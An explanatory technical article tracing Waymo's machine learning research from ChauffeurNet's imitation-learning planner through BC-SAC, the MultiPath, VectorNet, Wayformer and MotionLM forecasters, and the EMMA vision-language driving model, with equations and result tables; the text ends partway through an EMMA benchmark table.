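# Waymo's machine learning research, from ChauffeurNet to EMMA and the Waymo Foundation Model

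## ChauffeurNet, 2018: learning to drive by imitation, and why imitation was not enough

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in the United States. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company in 2016, according to *Waymo*, a short history from X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects. The project started before the boom in deep neural networks. In its early years it relied on many specialised models, each with a narrow job such as detecting pedestrians or registering when a traffic light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early industry designs of this kind as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale.

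A modular driving system is built from separate parts joined by interfaces that engineers define. Waymo has publicly described its own system as having three main parts. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and headings. Behaviour prediction estimates what each of those objects will do next. The planner chooses the vehicle's trajectory, a list of future positions at fixed time steps. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported this breakdown from a company document, and Waymo (2020) gave the same one in a safety report.

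An end-to-end model replaces the whole chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory or to steering and braking. The idea is old. ALVINN, a project of the 1980s, used a small neural network to follow a road from camera and laser data. Waymo's first published attempt at a learned driver, ChauffeurNet, was more cautious and replaced only the planner. Its input was a mid-level representation, a processed description of the scene with boxes for vehicles and lines for lanes, which an existing perception system supplied. (Waymo's published work on driving from camera images came later, with EMMA in 2024.)

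### Why copying a good driver goes wrong

Waymo had millions of miles of recorded driving, so the obvious way to train a planner was imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded expert behaviour. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers give the model a recorded situation, compare its output with what the expert did next, and adjust the model to shrink the difference. They repeat this many millions of times.

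When the model drives, its own outputs determine its later inputs, and behaviour cloning does not prepare it for the inputs that its mistakes produce. Suppose it steers slightly too far left and the car ends up 30 centimetres off the lane centre. Expert drivers are rarely that far off, so the model has few examples to go on and its next output is likely to be worse. That takes the car into a situation even less like the training data.

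Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the learned driver π disagrees with the expert π* in situations drawn from the expert's own driving. Let J be the total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing at most 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

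The bound grows with the square of T because the model might slip at any of T steps, and one slip can spoil up to T steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, a model whose mistakes did not spread would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. Some problems do reach this worst case. In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, the learner drives, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the learner got into, and those answers are added to the training data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of extra mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

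*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic growth in error if it uses a logarithmic loss and certain other conditions hold. But in driving, steering and acceleration vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in such systems the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system itself is stable.

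In open-loop evaluation, researchers compare a model's predicted trajectory with a recording and never let the model drive. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions change its next inputs. Only closed-loop tests can reveal compounding errors. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they also often penalise good alternatives to what the human did, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its survey of the field.

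### What ChauffeurNet takes in and puts out

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, describe a network whose input is a stack of top-down images, something like a video game map with the car at a fixed spot. Each image is 400 by 400 pixels at 20 centimetres per pixel, so it covers a square 80 metres on a side, with 64 metres of it ahead of the car. Separate images carry different kinds of information:

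- the road map, with lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs
- traffic lights over the past second, drawn as grey levels along the lanes they control
- speed limits
- the intended route, of the kind a navigation app produces
- the car's own outline
- other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the past second, drawn as boxes
- the car's own past positions, drawn as a trail of dots going back up to eight seconds

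FeatureNet, a convolutional network (the standard kind for processing images), condenses this stack into features that describe the surroundings and the route. Those features go to AgentRNN, a recurrent network, which runs repeatedly and takes its earlier outputs as input. On each pass, AgentRNN estimates the probability that each pixel is the car's next position, and the system takes the most probable one. A small additional network refines that position to a fraction of a pixel and estimates heading and speed. AgentRNN also produces a heatmap of the area the car's body will probably cover.

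Recurrent networks usually learn what to store in memory, but in ChauffeurNet the engineers specified it. The memory is an image. After each pass, the system marks the pixel it has chosen as a waypoint and feeds the marked image into the next pass. Ten passes produce ten waypoints 0.2 seconds apart, covering two seconds of future driving. The full calculation takes 160 milliseconds on a 2018-era graphics processor.

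A separate controller converts ChauffeurNet's ten waypoints into steering and acceleration within the limits of the particular vehicle. Bansal and colleagues give this as a reason for predicting a trajectory rather than steering and acceleration directly, since different vehicles need different commands to follow the same path.

ChauffeurNet uses mid-level input mainly because a network that doesn't have to learn perception or vehicle control needs fewer examples. This input also made the rest of the project possible, because moving the car half a metre sideways on a drawn map is trivial, while producing the camera and laser data it would have recorded there is hard.

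### Four changes to plain imitation

The training set contained about 26 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. (The paper's abstract says 30 million, but 60 days at one example every 0.2 seconds comes to about 26 million.) Even so, the purely imitative model would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to pass. Using DAgger would have meant putting expert drivers into new and possibly dangerous situations. Bansal and colleagues wanted to see how far they could get with recorded data alone.

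The model receives the car's past motion as input, and in the recordings that motion comes from an expert driver who has already begun to brake for a stop sign. The network can therefore "cheat", in the paper's word, by learning that a car that is slowing down will keep slowing down, and score well in training without using the stop sign. When the model drives, no expert has started braking for the sign, so the car drives past it without stopping. A fairly simple fix, past-motion dropout, removes the history from half the training examples, leaving only the current position, so the network has to use the rest of the image to predict the stop.

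To teach the model to recover from drift, the team added artificial drift to the training data. They took a recorded trajectory, kept its start and end, and moved the midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis while turning the heading by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the displaced midpoint and the end. The second half of the curve demonstrates how to return from the displaced position. These perturbed examples count for only a tenth as much as real ones in training, to reduce the risk that the model learns to swerve.

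Some perturbed trajectories run into other cars or off the road. The team kept these on purpose, because they give the third change something to work on. Expert recordings contain no collisions, so a model that merely copies them has no direct evidence that collisions are bad. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a collision loss, a penalty that training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{coll}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} O_k(x,y)\,B_k(x,y)$$

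W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels. B_k(x, y) is the model's probability that its own car will cover pixel (x, y) at step k, and O_k(x, y) is 1 if another road user was on that pixel then and 0 if not. The sum adds up the probability that the model assigns to occupied pixels, so the penalty is zero if the predicted car doesn't overlap any real object. Without the artificial collisions in the perturbed data, the penalty would soon be close to zero almost everywhere, because even a half-trained model predicts positions near the expert's, and the expert hit nothing.

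An on-road loss does the same for pixels outside the drivable area. A geometry loss penalises departures from the shape of the target path, regardless of speed. The remaining "environment losses", as the paper calls them, come from two side tasks, predicting where other road users will be and predicting which areas are road.

If a perturbed example ends in a collision, the collision loss pushes the model away from it while the imitation loss pushes the model to copy it. To reduce this conflict, the fourth change, imitation dropout, switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, leaving only the environment losses.

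### The results, and a misleading score

The team trained five models, M0 to M4, adding the ingredients in turn, and tested each in simulation. All five handled stop signs, red lights, and lane following on straight and curved roads. Their results differed in three harder situations, each with 20 variations. The percentages below, from *ChauffeurNet*, are the share of successful runs.

| Model | Passes a parked car | Recovers from a perturbation | Slows for a slow car |
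| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M0: imitation with past-motion dropout | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| M1: M0 plus perturbed trajectories | 55% | 50% | 95% |
| M2: M1 plus environment losses | 40% | 50% | 95% |
| M3: M2 with imitation at half weight | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| M4: M2 with imitation dropout | 90% | 100% | 85% |

The models differed most in the parked-car test. M0 hit the parked car in half the runs and got stuck behind it in another 30%, while M4 hit it in 10%, or two runs. Bansal and colleagues point out that in some variations the approach was too fast for any driver to steer round the parked car, so the 10% does not measure absolute ability. In the recovery test, the car approached a curve already off centre and pointing the wrong way. M0 never recovered, and M1 and M2 recovered in the slower half of the runs.

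M2, which added the environment losses, did slightly worse than M1 with the parked car (eight successes against eleven, which may well be chance) and no better elsewhere. These losses seem to have helped only once the imitation losses had less influence on training.

M4 did worse than M3 behind a slow car, succeeding in 17 of 20 runs while M3 succeeded in all 20. In two of the most extreme cases, M4 tried to go around the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road. A model that has learned to go around obstacles will sometimes do so when it should brake. Each result in the table comes from only 20 runs, and the parked-car runs used just four locations, so the table supports little more than ranking the models where they differ widely.

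The team also checked whether M4 was responding to the right things by running 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign in the image, and 20 with and without other vehicles. Every time, M4 stopped if there was a reason to and otherwise kept driving.

ChauffeurNet also reports an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. It used the standard measure of accuracy, displacement error, which is the distance between predicted and recorded positions. M0 had a lower error than M4, even though M0 never recovered from a perturbation and passed only one parked car in five. This makes sense because M0 was trained only to match the recordings, while half of M4's training examples were used for something else. Choosing between the two on displacement error would therefore have meant picking the model that drove worse. The measure was more informative on perturbed recordings, where M0 had larger errors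 than M1.

That finding has held up. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score. The planner with the lowest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop scores, which check for collisions, road departures and progress, tracked closed-loop performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though the sample was only eight planners and the ranking still put some of them in the wrong order. Waymo researchers found in 2025 that open-loop and closed-loop results can also improve together among models of the same family.

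### On a real car

After the simulations, Waymo replaced the usual planner on a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with M4. *Learning to Drive* (2018), a Waymo blog post, says the minivan followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns on a private test track. The 2018 paper describes driving "in the real world"; in the conference version, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2019) specify Waymo's test facility. The evidence consists of videos, which show that a learned planner could drive a physical car in closed loop, a notable result for a model that had never practised driving. The videos give no failure rate and include no public traffic.

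Bansal and colleagues wrote that the model was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", meaning conventional planners. Its 64-metre view was too short for some merges and for turns from fast roads. It could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs. It sometimes proposed turns that the car could not physically make, and it still occasionally got stuck when edging past obstacles at low speed. In 2018 Waymo relied on a different planner, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning and which the company had refined over 10 million miles on public roads. Waymo suggested that parts of ChauffeurNet might be added to that planner, rather than replace it, or might provide more realistic traffic in simulation.

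### Adding reinforcement learning

The paper ends by arguing that the key to better performance would be thorough exploration of rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding or penalising the results. Waymo had held off because the method needs simulated road users who behave like real ones. Otherwise, the model learns to drive in unrealistic traffic.

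Four years later Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried it at scale. The team, from Waymo, Google and Berkeley, combined behaviour cloning with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, and named the result BC-SAC. Leaving aside a term that encourages varied actions, the model π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

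The left term is the expected total reward R for taking actions a in situations s while the model drives, with γ discounting later rewards. The right term is the probability the model gives to the actions in the expert data D, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the model in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it in situations the experts never met.

The reward could be simple because the model learned driving style by imitation. It penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and each penalty increases as the gap closes. Unlike ChauffeurNet's collision loss, which was applied to recorded and perturbed examples, these penalties depend on the model's own driving over a whole simulated run.

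The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues identified the hard segments with a classifier that estimates how likely one of Waymo's internal planners is to have a collision or near miss in each one. They counted a run as a failure if the car hit anything or left the road. The figures below are for models trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

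| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress along route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The main result is that the failure rate on the hardest segments fell to 2.59%, from 4.21% with MGAIL, the best pure imitation method, a reduction of 38%. MGAIL is a stronger baseline than behaviour cloning because it also trains by driving in the simulator, where it gets practice at dealing with its own errors. The improvement over MGAIL therefore shows that explicit penalties for danger provided a benefit that closed-loop practice alone did not.

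BC-SAC's advantage disappeared across all segments, where MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the gap was about the size of the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered only 88% of the distance the expert drove, compared with 97% for MGAIL, so some of its safety may have come from making less progress. In further experiments, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

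Other road users in this simulator replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car, the same problem that had put Waymo off reinforcement learning in 2018. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures by cause. The largest group, 15, were cases where the car had departed from the recording and another road user then ran into it. The corresponding figure for MGAIL was 6. A human driver would have braked in some of those cases, so the simulator probably overstates BC-SAC's failures. It also cannot test whether the model can negotiate a merge with someone who responds. Lu and colleagues named reactive simulated road users as the next step.

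## Forecasting what other road users will do: MultiPath, VectorNet and MotionLM, 2019–2023

The simulator in the BC-SAC study replayed the recorded movements of other road users. On a real road, a car's planner depends instead on motion forecasting, which predicts road users' trajectories from their recent movement and their surroundings. This is difficult mainly because one scene usually has several plausible futures. A car approaching a junction may turn left, go straight or turn right, and often nothing visible shows which it will do.

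*MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) illustrated the problem with a simulated three-way junction. Vehicles took the left, middle and right paths with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with small deviations along the way. A model trained to output a single trajectory learned to predict the mean of all the paths, because that minimises its expected squared error.

Suppose the left and right paths end 20 metres either side of the middle one. The mean path then ends at 0.3 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = −2, or 2 metres to the left of the middle path, where no vehicle goes. The model in the experiment also estimated its own uncertainty, which grew as the paths diverged, so it predicted a widening range of positions centred on the wrong path. A planner needs a more specific forecast, such as a 30% chance that the other car will cross the autonomous vehicle's lane.

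### MultiPath: choosing from a set of typical trajectories

MultiPath separates uncertainty about what a driver intends to do from uncertainty about exactly how they will do it. To represent intentions, the team took recorded trajectories, shifted and rotated them to start at the same point, facing the same way, and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The average of each group became an anchor, a typical trajectory that stays fixed from then on. One anchor might look like a gentle left turn and another like a car slowing down, though the anchors have no labels.

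For each road user in a new scene, the network gives every anchor a probability. It also predicts an offset for each time step of each anchor, which bends the anchor to fit the actual road, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the resulting position. Together these make a Gaussian mixture:

$$p(s|x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(a^k|x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\left(s_t \,\middle|\, a_t^k + \mu_t^k(x),\ \Sigma_t^k(x)\right)$$

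Here x is the scene, s is a possible future trajectory and s_t is its position at step t. The probability of anchor k is π(a^k|x). The Gaussian for step t is centred on the anchor's position a_t^k plus the offset μ_t^k, and Σ_t^k sets its spread. At the toy junction, MultiPath with three anchors recovered the three probabilities.

Training is difficult because a recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. MultiPath assigns each recorded trajectory to its nearest anchor, raises that anchor's probability, and adjusts only that anchor's offsets and spread. Fitting the whole mixture directly is hard and often causes mode collapse, in which several components converge on the same common future and rarer futures disappear. With the nearest-anchor rule, a recorded left turn always trains a left-turn anchor. Another method, Min-of-K, predicts several trajectories without fixed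 anchors and trains whichever is closest to the recorded one. At the toy junction, it started with five trajectories but eventually used only one or two.

The real-data test used about 200 hours of driving from several North American cities, with forecasts up to six seconds ahead. Most recorded vehicles are parked or moving straight at constant speed, so the team capped each type of trajectory at 5% of the dataset. The table gives average displacement error in metres for model versions that predict positions without a spread.

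| Method | Most likely trajectory | Best of five trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line at constant speed | 3.26 | – |
| Network with a single trajectory | 1.17 | – |
| Min-of-K | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| MultiPath | 1.17 | 0.58 |

MultiPath's single most likely trajectory was no more accurate than that of the network that outputs only one. Its advantage came from the alternative trajectories it predicted. Almost any model will do better with five guesses than with one, so the comparison with Min-of-K is more informative. Min-of-K also had several guesses, but its error was 50% higher than MultiPath's. In versions that predicted a spread, MultiPath also assigned a higher probability to the recorded trajectories than the single-trajectory network did, with a log-likelihood of 4.37 against 3.64.

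### VectorNet: replacing the drawn map

Traditional forecasters used rules about the road map to generate candidate futures. MultiPath got its candidates from data, but engineers still had to draw the scene as a stack of top-down images, much as they did for ChauffeurNet. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) questioned that step in *VectorNet*. A high-definition map is already a structured list of lanes, crossings and signs with exact coordinates. Drawing it means choosing a colour for each kind of feature and losing detail smaller than a pixel, and the network then has to recover the structure from the image.

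Representing the scene as an image also takes a lot of computation. In the team's image-based model, shrinking the pixels from 1 metre to 25 centimetres cut the error in predicted positions three seconds ahead from 1.32 to 1.16 metres on Waymo's data, but took 16 times as many operations. And because a convolutional network combines nearby pixels first, it has trouble connecting a car with a lane merge far ahead.

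VectorNet works from the coordinates directly. For a lane boundary, it takes points at equal distances along the curve and joins each to the next with a short arrow, or vector. For a moving vehicle, it takes the position every 0.1 seconds and does the same. A chain of vectors from one object is a polyline. Each vector is a short list of numbers:

$$v_i = [d_i^s,\ d_i^e,\ a_i,\ j]$$

The first two entries are the start and end coordinates, a_i holds attributes such as the object type, speed limit or time, and j identifies the polyline. An average scene in Waymo's data had 17 road polylines made of 205 vectors and 59 road-user polylines made of 590 vectors.

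The network first processes each polyline separately, using a small neural network to turn every vector into a list of features. Max-pooling then takes the largest value of each feature across the polyline. The network attaches this summary to each vector and repeats the process, three times in all. A final round of max-pooling produces one list of features for the whole lane or track.

Then self-attention links the polylines to one another. From each polyline's features, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the query of one polyline with the keys of all of them, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

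$$\text{softmax}(P_Q P_K^{\top})\,P_V$$

P_Q, P_K and P_V hold the queries, keys and values of all the polylines. Every polyline connects directly to every other, so the network can relate polylines however far apart they are. In one of the paper's examples, the network gave most weight to the two right-turn lanes open to a car at a junction. A small final network predicts the car's trajectory from its updated features.

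Gao and colleagues added a second training task, borrowed from language models that learn by filling in missing words. They hid the features of randomly chosen polylines, leaving only a rough location, and trained the network to reconstruct them from the rest of the scene. Waymo's 2020 blog post *VectorNet* gives the example of a stop sign hidden by foliage, which a driver can guess is there from the layout of the junction. On Argoverse, a public forecasting benchmark, the extra task cut the three-second error from 3.84 to 3.67 metres.

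The best image-based model had an error of 4.49 metres on the same data, 22% higher than VectorNet's. On Waymo's own data the two tied at 1.00 metre, probably because that set includes many stationary vehicles, which are easy for either model. VectorNet had 72,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), over 70% fewer than the image model's 246,000. For a typical scene with 30 vehicles, it needed about 1.2 billion operations against 10.6 billion, close to the tenfold reduction claimed in the paper. This advantage shrinks as road users are added, to about fivefold with 50, because VectorNet recalculates the scene from each vehicle's viewpoint while the image model reuses most of its computation.

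On Argoverse's held-out test set, VectorNet reduced the best published three-second error from 4.17 to 4.01 metres. Those figures are for one predicted trajectory per vehicle, so VectorNet had the averaging problem that MultiPath was built to solve. Gao and colleagues described MultiPath's anchors as complementary to their work, since MultiPath improved the output and VectorNet improved the input.

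### MultiPath++ and Wayformer

*MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas by replacing the images with polylines, and also dropped the separate clustering step. Most fixed anchors suit any given scene badly, so MultiPath needed many and discarded most of them. MultiPath++ learns its anchors along with the rest of the network, as lists of numbers that the network converts into trajectories for each scene. Learned anchors reduced the error eight seconds ahead, for the best of six trajectories, from 2.99 metres with k-means anchors to 2.31 metres. MultiPath had found that models without fixed anchors collapse. Varadarajan and colleagues suggested richer inputs, a better network and larger training batches as possible reasons why theirs did not, but did not test these separately.

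MultiPath++ still had a specially designed component for each type of input. Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022), in *Wayformer*, replaced these with one transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. Wayformer converts road segments, traffic lights and the movements of road users into lists of the same length, then applies self-attention to them as a single sequence. To reduce computation, its first layer can condense the sequence into a smaller set of learned summaries, which made the models 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy. Separate components still worked better when forecasts had to take less than 16 milliseconds. Wayformer beat MultiPath++ only narrowly, so its simplicity is the stronger argument for it. Nayakanti and colleagues also tried Wayformer models on autonomous vehicles and reported "good understanding of the scene", but gave no figures.

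Both papers used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes from six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues released it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The dataset's main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores well if it gives high probability to trajectories close to the recorded one. The score is averaged over eight kinds of movement, so U-turns count as much as driving straight. It also penalises confident wrong guesses, unlike the displacement error of the best guess, which tends to fall as a model makes more guesses. Wayformer reached an mAP of 0.419 and MultiPath++ reached 0.409.

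### MotionLM: trajectories as sentences

All the models described so far forecast each road user separately. Suppose a car and a cyclist are approaching the same crossing point, and each is equally likely to go first. Separate forecasts give each a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait, though one nearly always yields to the other. A planner that uses such forecasts has to account for futures that almost never happen.

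*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the motion of road users jointly, using the method of language models. A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. MotionLM produces motion tokens, each representing a small movement over half a second, so an eight-second trajectory has 16 tokens.

MotionLM's vocabulary has only 169 tokens because each token describes how a vehicle's movement over half a second differs from its previous movement. Vehicles rarely change speed abruptly, so 13 options along each of two axes are enough (13 × 13 = 169). Encoding the movement itself would mean covering up to 18 metres in either direction along each axis, and dividing that range into 128 steps per axis would require 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens. A car driving straight at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres per token. The zero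 token repeats those 5 metres, and the token one step lower on the forward axis gives about 4.7 metres, which is gentle braking.

A Wayformer-style encoder processes the map, the traffic lights and recent movements. A second transformer, the decoder, then produces the tokens. For N road users over T steps, the joint probability is

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T|S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

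S is the scene, a_t^n is the token for road user n at step t, and A_{<t} is all road users' tokens before that step. At each step the model chooses a token for everyone at once, based on what everyone has done so far. If a cyclist starts to cross, a car can brake half a second later. Seff and colleagues justify this delay by noting that human drivers generally take at least half a second to release the accelerator after a vehicle ahead brakes.

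During training, the model receives the recorded tokens up to some point and learns to give high probability to the recorded next ones. This is next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model. To generate different futures, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the car may go first in one run and the cyclist in another. Seff and colleagues generated up to 512 such runs from each copy of the model and clustered them into six joint futures with probabilities. MotionLM therefore needs no anchors, fixed or learned, and no separate step to decide which trajectories belong together. Engineers still choose the step size, the vocabulary and the final clustering.

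Next-token training is also a form of imitation learning, and Seff and colleagues acknowledge that errors can compound as they did in ChauffeurNet. They still got good forecasts, and suspect that coarse tokens help by hiding small inaccuracies. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, show another limit of imitation. In simulation, vehicles stop too close to a pedestrian or to the car in front, and do better after further training on preferences between the model's outputs.

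### How well MotionLM forecasts interactions

The main test was the interactive part of Waymo's dataset, where a model must forecast two road users together. MotionLM came first with an mAP of 0.2178, 6% higher than the previous leader, JFP, at 0.2050. JFP forecasts road users separately and then scores pairs of trajectories. Its average displacement error was slightly lower than MotionLM's, at 0.88 metres against 0.89. MotionLM had a miss rate of 41%, which is the share of cases where none of its six joint forecasts was close enough for both road users. It came second at forecasting road users one at a time.

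A more direct test of joint forecasting compared MotionLM with a version whose decoder forecast the two road users separately. That version predicted collisions 38% more often. In one scene, it predicted that a turning car would hit a crossing cyclist, while MotionLM predicted that the car would yield.

The winning entry combined eight separately trained copies of the model. This raised mAP on the validation data to 0.215, from an average of 0.169 for single copies. One copy took 138 milliseconds to generate 256 runs for two road users on a graphics processor of the time. For settings where speed matters, Seff and colleagues planned to use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs.

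MotionLM can also forecast how one road user would respond if another followed a fixed trajectory, which matters for planning. Seff and colleagues tested two versions, one that revealed the fixed trajectory step by step and one that revealed all of it at the start. Revealing everything raised a variant of mAP by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for the step-by-step version, but it can be dangerous, for example when an autonomous car is waiting behind another vehicle. In the recordings, when the rear car moves forward, the front car has nearly always moved first. A model given the rear car's full trajectory therefore predicts that the front car will get out of the way, and driving into it looks safe. The step-by-step version avoids this particular mistake, though Seff and colleagues don't claim that it learns true cause and effect.

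### What the perception system leaves out

From MultiPath to MotionLM, every model started from a list of road users that a separate perception system had already detected and tracked. Chai and colleagues assumed that an "industry-grade perception system" would supply accurate positions. Ettinger and colleagues made this assumption easier to satisfy by producing the benchmark's tracks offline, with larger models than a car could run in real time and sensor data from after the moment in question. MultiPath++, Wayformer and MotionLM were therefore scored without much of the noise that a forecaster would face on the road. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) scaled up MotionLM's design but still used the output of perception as input.

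A list of boxes also omits information a human driver would use. Nayakanti and colleagues mention visual cues from pedestrians and the angle of a car's wheels, and suggest that training perception and forecasting together could help. *MoST* (2024) took a step in that direction by adding features from cameras and lidar, a laser scanner, to Wayformer. In one example, the original model predicted that a car might run into a wall after a U-turn, and the version with sensor features did not.

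## EMMA, 2024: driving with a vision-language model

In October 2024, Waymo published *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a vision-language model to turn camera images directly into a trajectory for the car. A vision-language model receives images and text and answers in text. Unlike MoST, which attached sensor features to a list of road users that a perception system had already found, EMMA does not use such a list.

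Waymo had two reasons for trying a vision-language model in place of a modular system. First, engineers design the interfaces between modules for certain situations, and those interfaces may not suit new ones. If a perception system is built to report cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it has no obvious way to report a ladder lying on a freeway to the planner. Second, a vision-language model has already learned from a vast amount of internet text and images, including many things that rarely appear in driving recordings.

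### A trajectory written as text

EMMA is based on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small member of Google's Gemini family. The team fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on new examples, in this case recorded drives. For planning, the model computes

$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = G(T_{\text{intent}},\ T_{\text{ego}},\ V)$$

G is Gemini and V is the set of images from cameras around the car. T_intent is a route command such as "turn left", and T_ego is the car's recent positions. The output is a list of future positions written in ordinary digits.

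In one published example, the prompt places the car at the coordinates 0.0, 0.0 and includes the command to go straight. Each position is a pair of numbers in metres, for distance ahead and distance to the side. The prompt lists ten past positions, starting about four metres behind the car at "-4.09, 0.01", along with recent accelerations and speeds, which rise from 0.94 to 3.98 metres per second. It also includes a request for the trajectory over the next five seconds. EMMA outputs 25 positions, 0.2 seconds apart, which begin "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" and end at "31.83, 0.22".

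This car is accelerating. It would cover about 20 metres in five seconds at a constant speed, and about 40 if it kept gaining speed at the same rate. In EMMA's trajectory it covers 32 metres, accelerating more gently and reaching about 8.5 metres per second. It never moves more than 28 centimetres sideways. As with ChauffeurNet, a separate step converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration.

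EMMA writes coordinates out as digits, which takes more tokens than describing the same movement with MotionLM's vocabulary of 169 special tokens. Hwang and colleagues accepted this so that every driving task could share one format and draw on what Gemini had learned from text. They found some support for this choice when they trained EMMA to describe lanes. Adding brackets, semicolons and the word "and" to the lists of coordinates improved the results by up to 10%, probably because the lists then looked more like the text Gemini was trained on.

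The basic version needs no human labels and no detailed map. It learns to give high probability to the positions the recorded car reached, so this is imitation learning again.

### Adding a written explanation

Another version of EMMA writes an explanation as well as a trajectory, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. The explanation has four parts:

- a description of the scene, including weather, time of day and lanes
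- the objects that matter most, with coordinates, such as a pedestrian 9.01 metres ahead and 3.22 metres to the side
- what those objects are doing, for example that the pedestrian is looking towards the road and may be about to cross
- one of 12 driving decisions, such as "Brake, then keep low speed"

The team generated the training explanations automatically. Existing perception and forecasting models identified the important objects, and Gemini described them and the scene. A simple rule derived the driving decision from the car's recorded speed at the start, after one second and after three seconds. This version of EMMA therefore still depends on specialised models, but only during training.

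On Waymo's internal data, explanations improved planning by up to 6.7%. The driving decision alone improved it by 3.0%, the important objects alone by 1.5%, and the two together by 5.7%. The scene description made no difference.

Hwang and colleagues also tried putting the trajectory before the explanation, and found no significant difference in quality. When time is short, a car could therefore use the trajectory without waiting for the explanation. The result also suggests that most of the benefit comes from training on explanations, since text written after the trajectory cannot have guided it.

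### One model for three tasks

Object detection fits the same format. EMMA writes each road user as seven numbers for position, size and heading, followed by a word such as "cyclist". For lane estimation, it lists points along each lane that the car could use. The prompt determines which task the model performs. Hwang and colleagues trained one model on planning, detection and lane estimation together and compared it with three models, each trained on one of these tasks.

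| Task | Gain from joint training | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Object detection | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Lane estimation | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements in all three areas, but the planning gain is only half its standard deviation, which is well within noise. Planning got 1.4% worse when paired with lane estimation alone, though that is also within noise. Detection improved by 5.6% when paired with planning and by only 1.6% when paired with lane estimation. The experiment is decent evidence that learning to drive helps a model perceive, but it doesn't show the reverse, which matters more for a planner.

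### How well EMMA plans

The first planning test used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long. Models receive two seconds of driving and predict the next three. The figures below are averages of the displacement errors at one, two and three seconds.

| Method | Average error (metres) |
| --- | --- |
| EMMA+ (EMMA with pre-training on internal data) | 0.29 |
| EMMA | 0.32 |
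| OmniDrive | 0.33 |
| BEV-Planner | 0.35 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 |
| EMMA from random initial weights | 0.37 |

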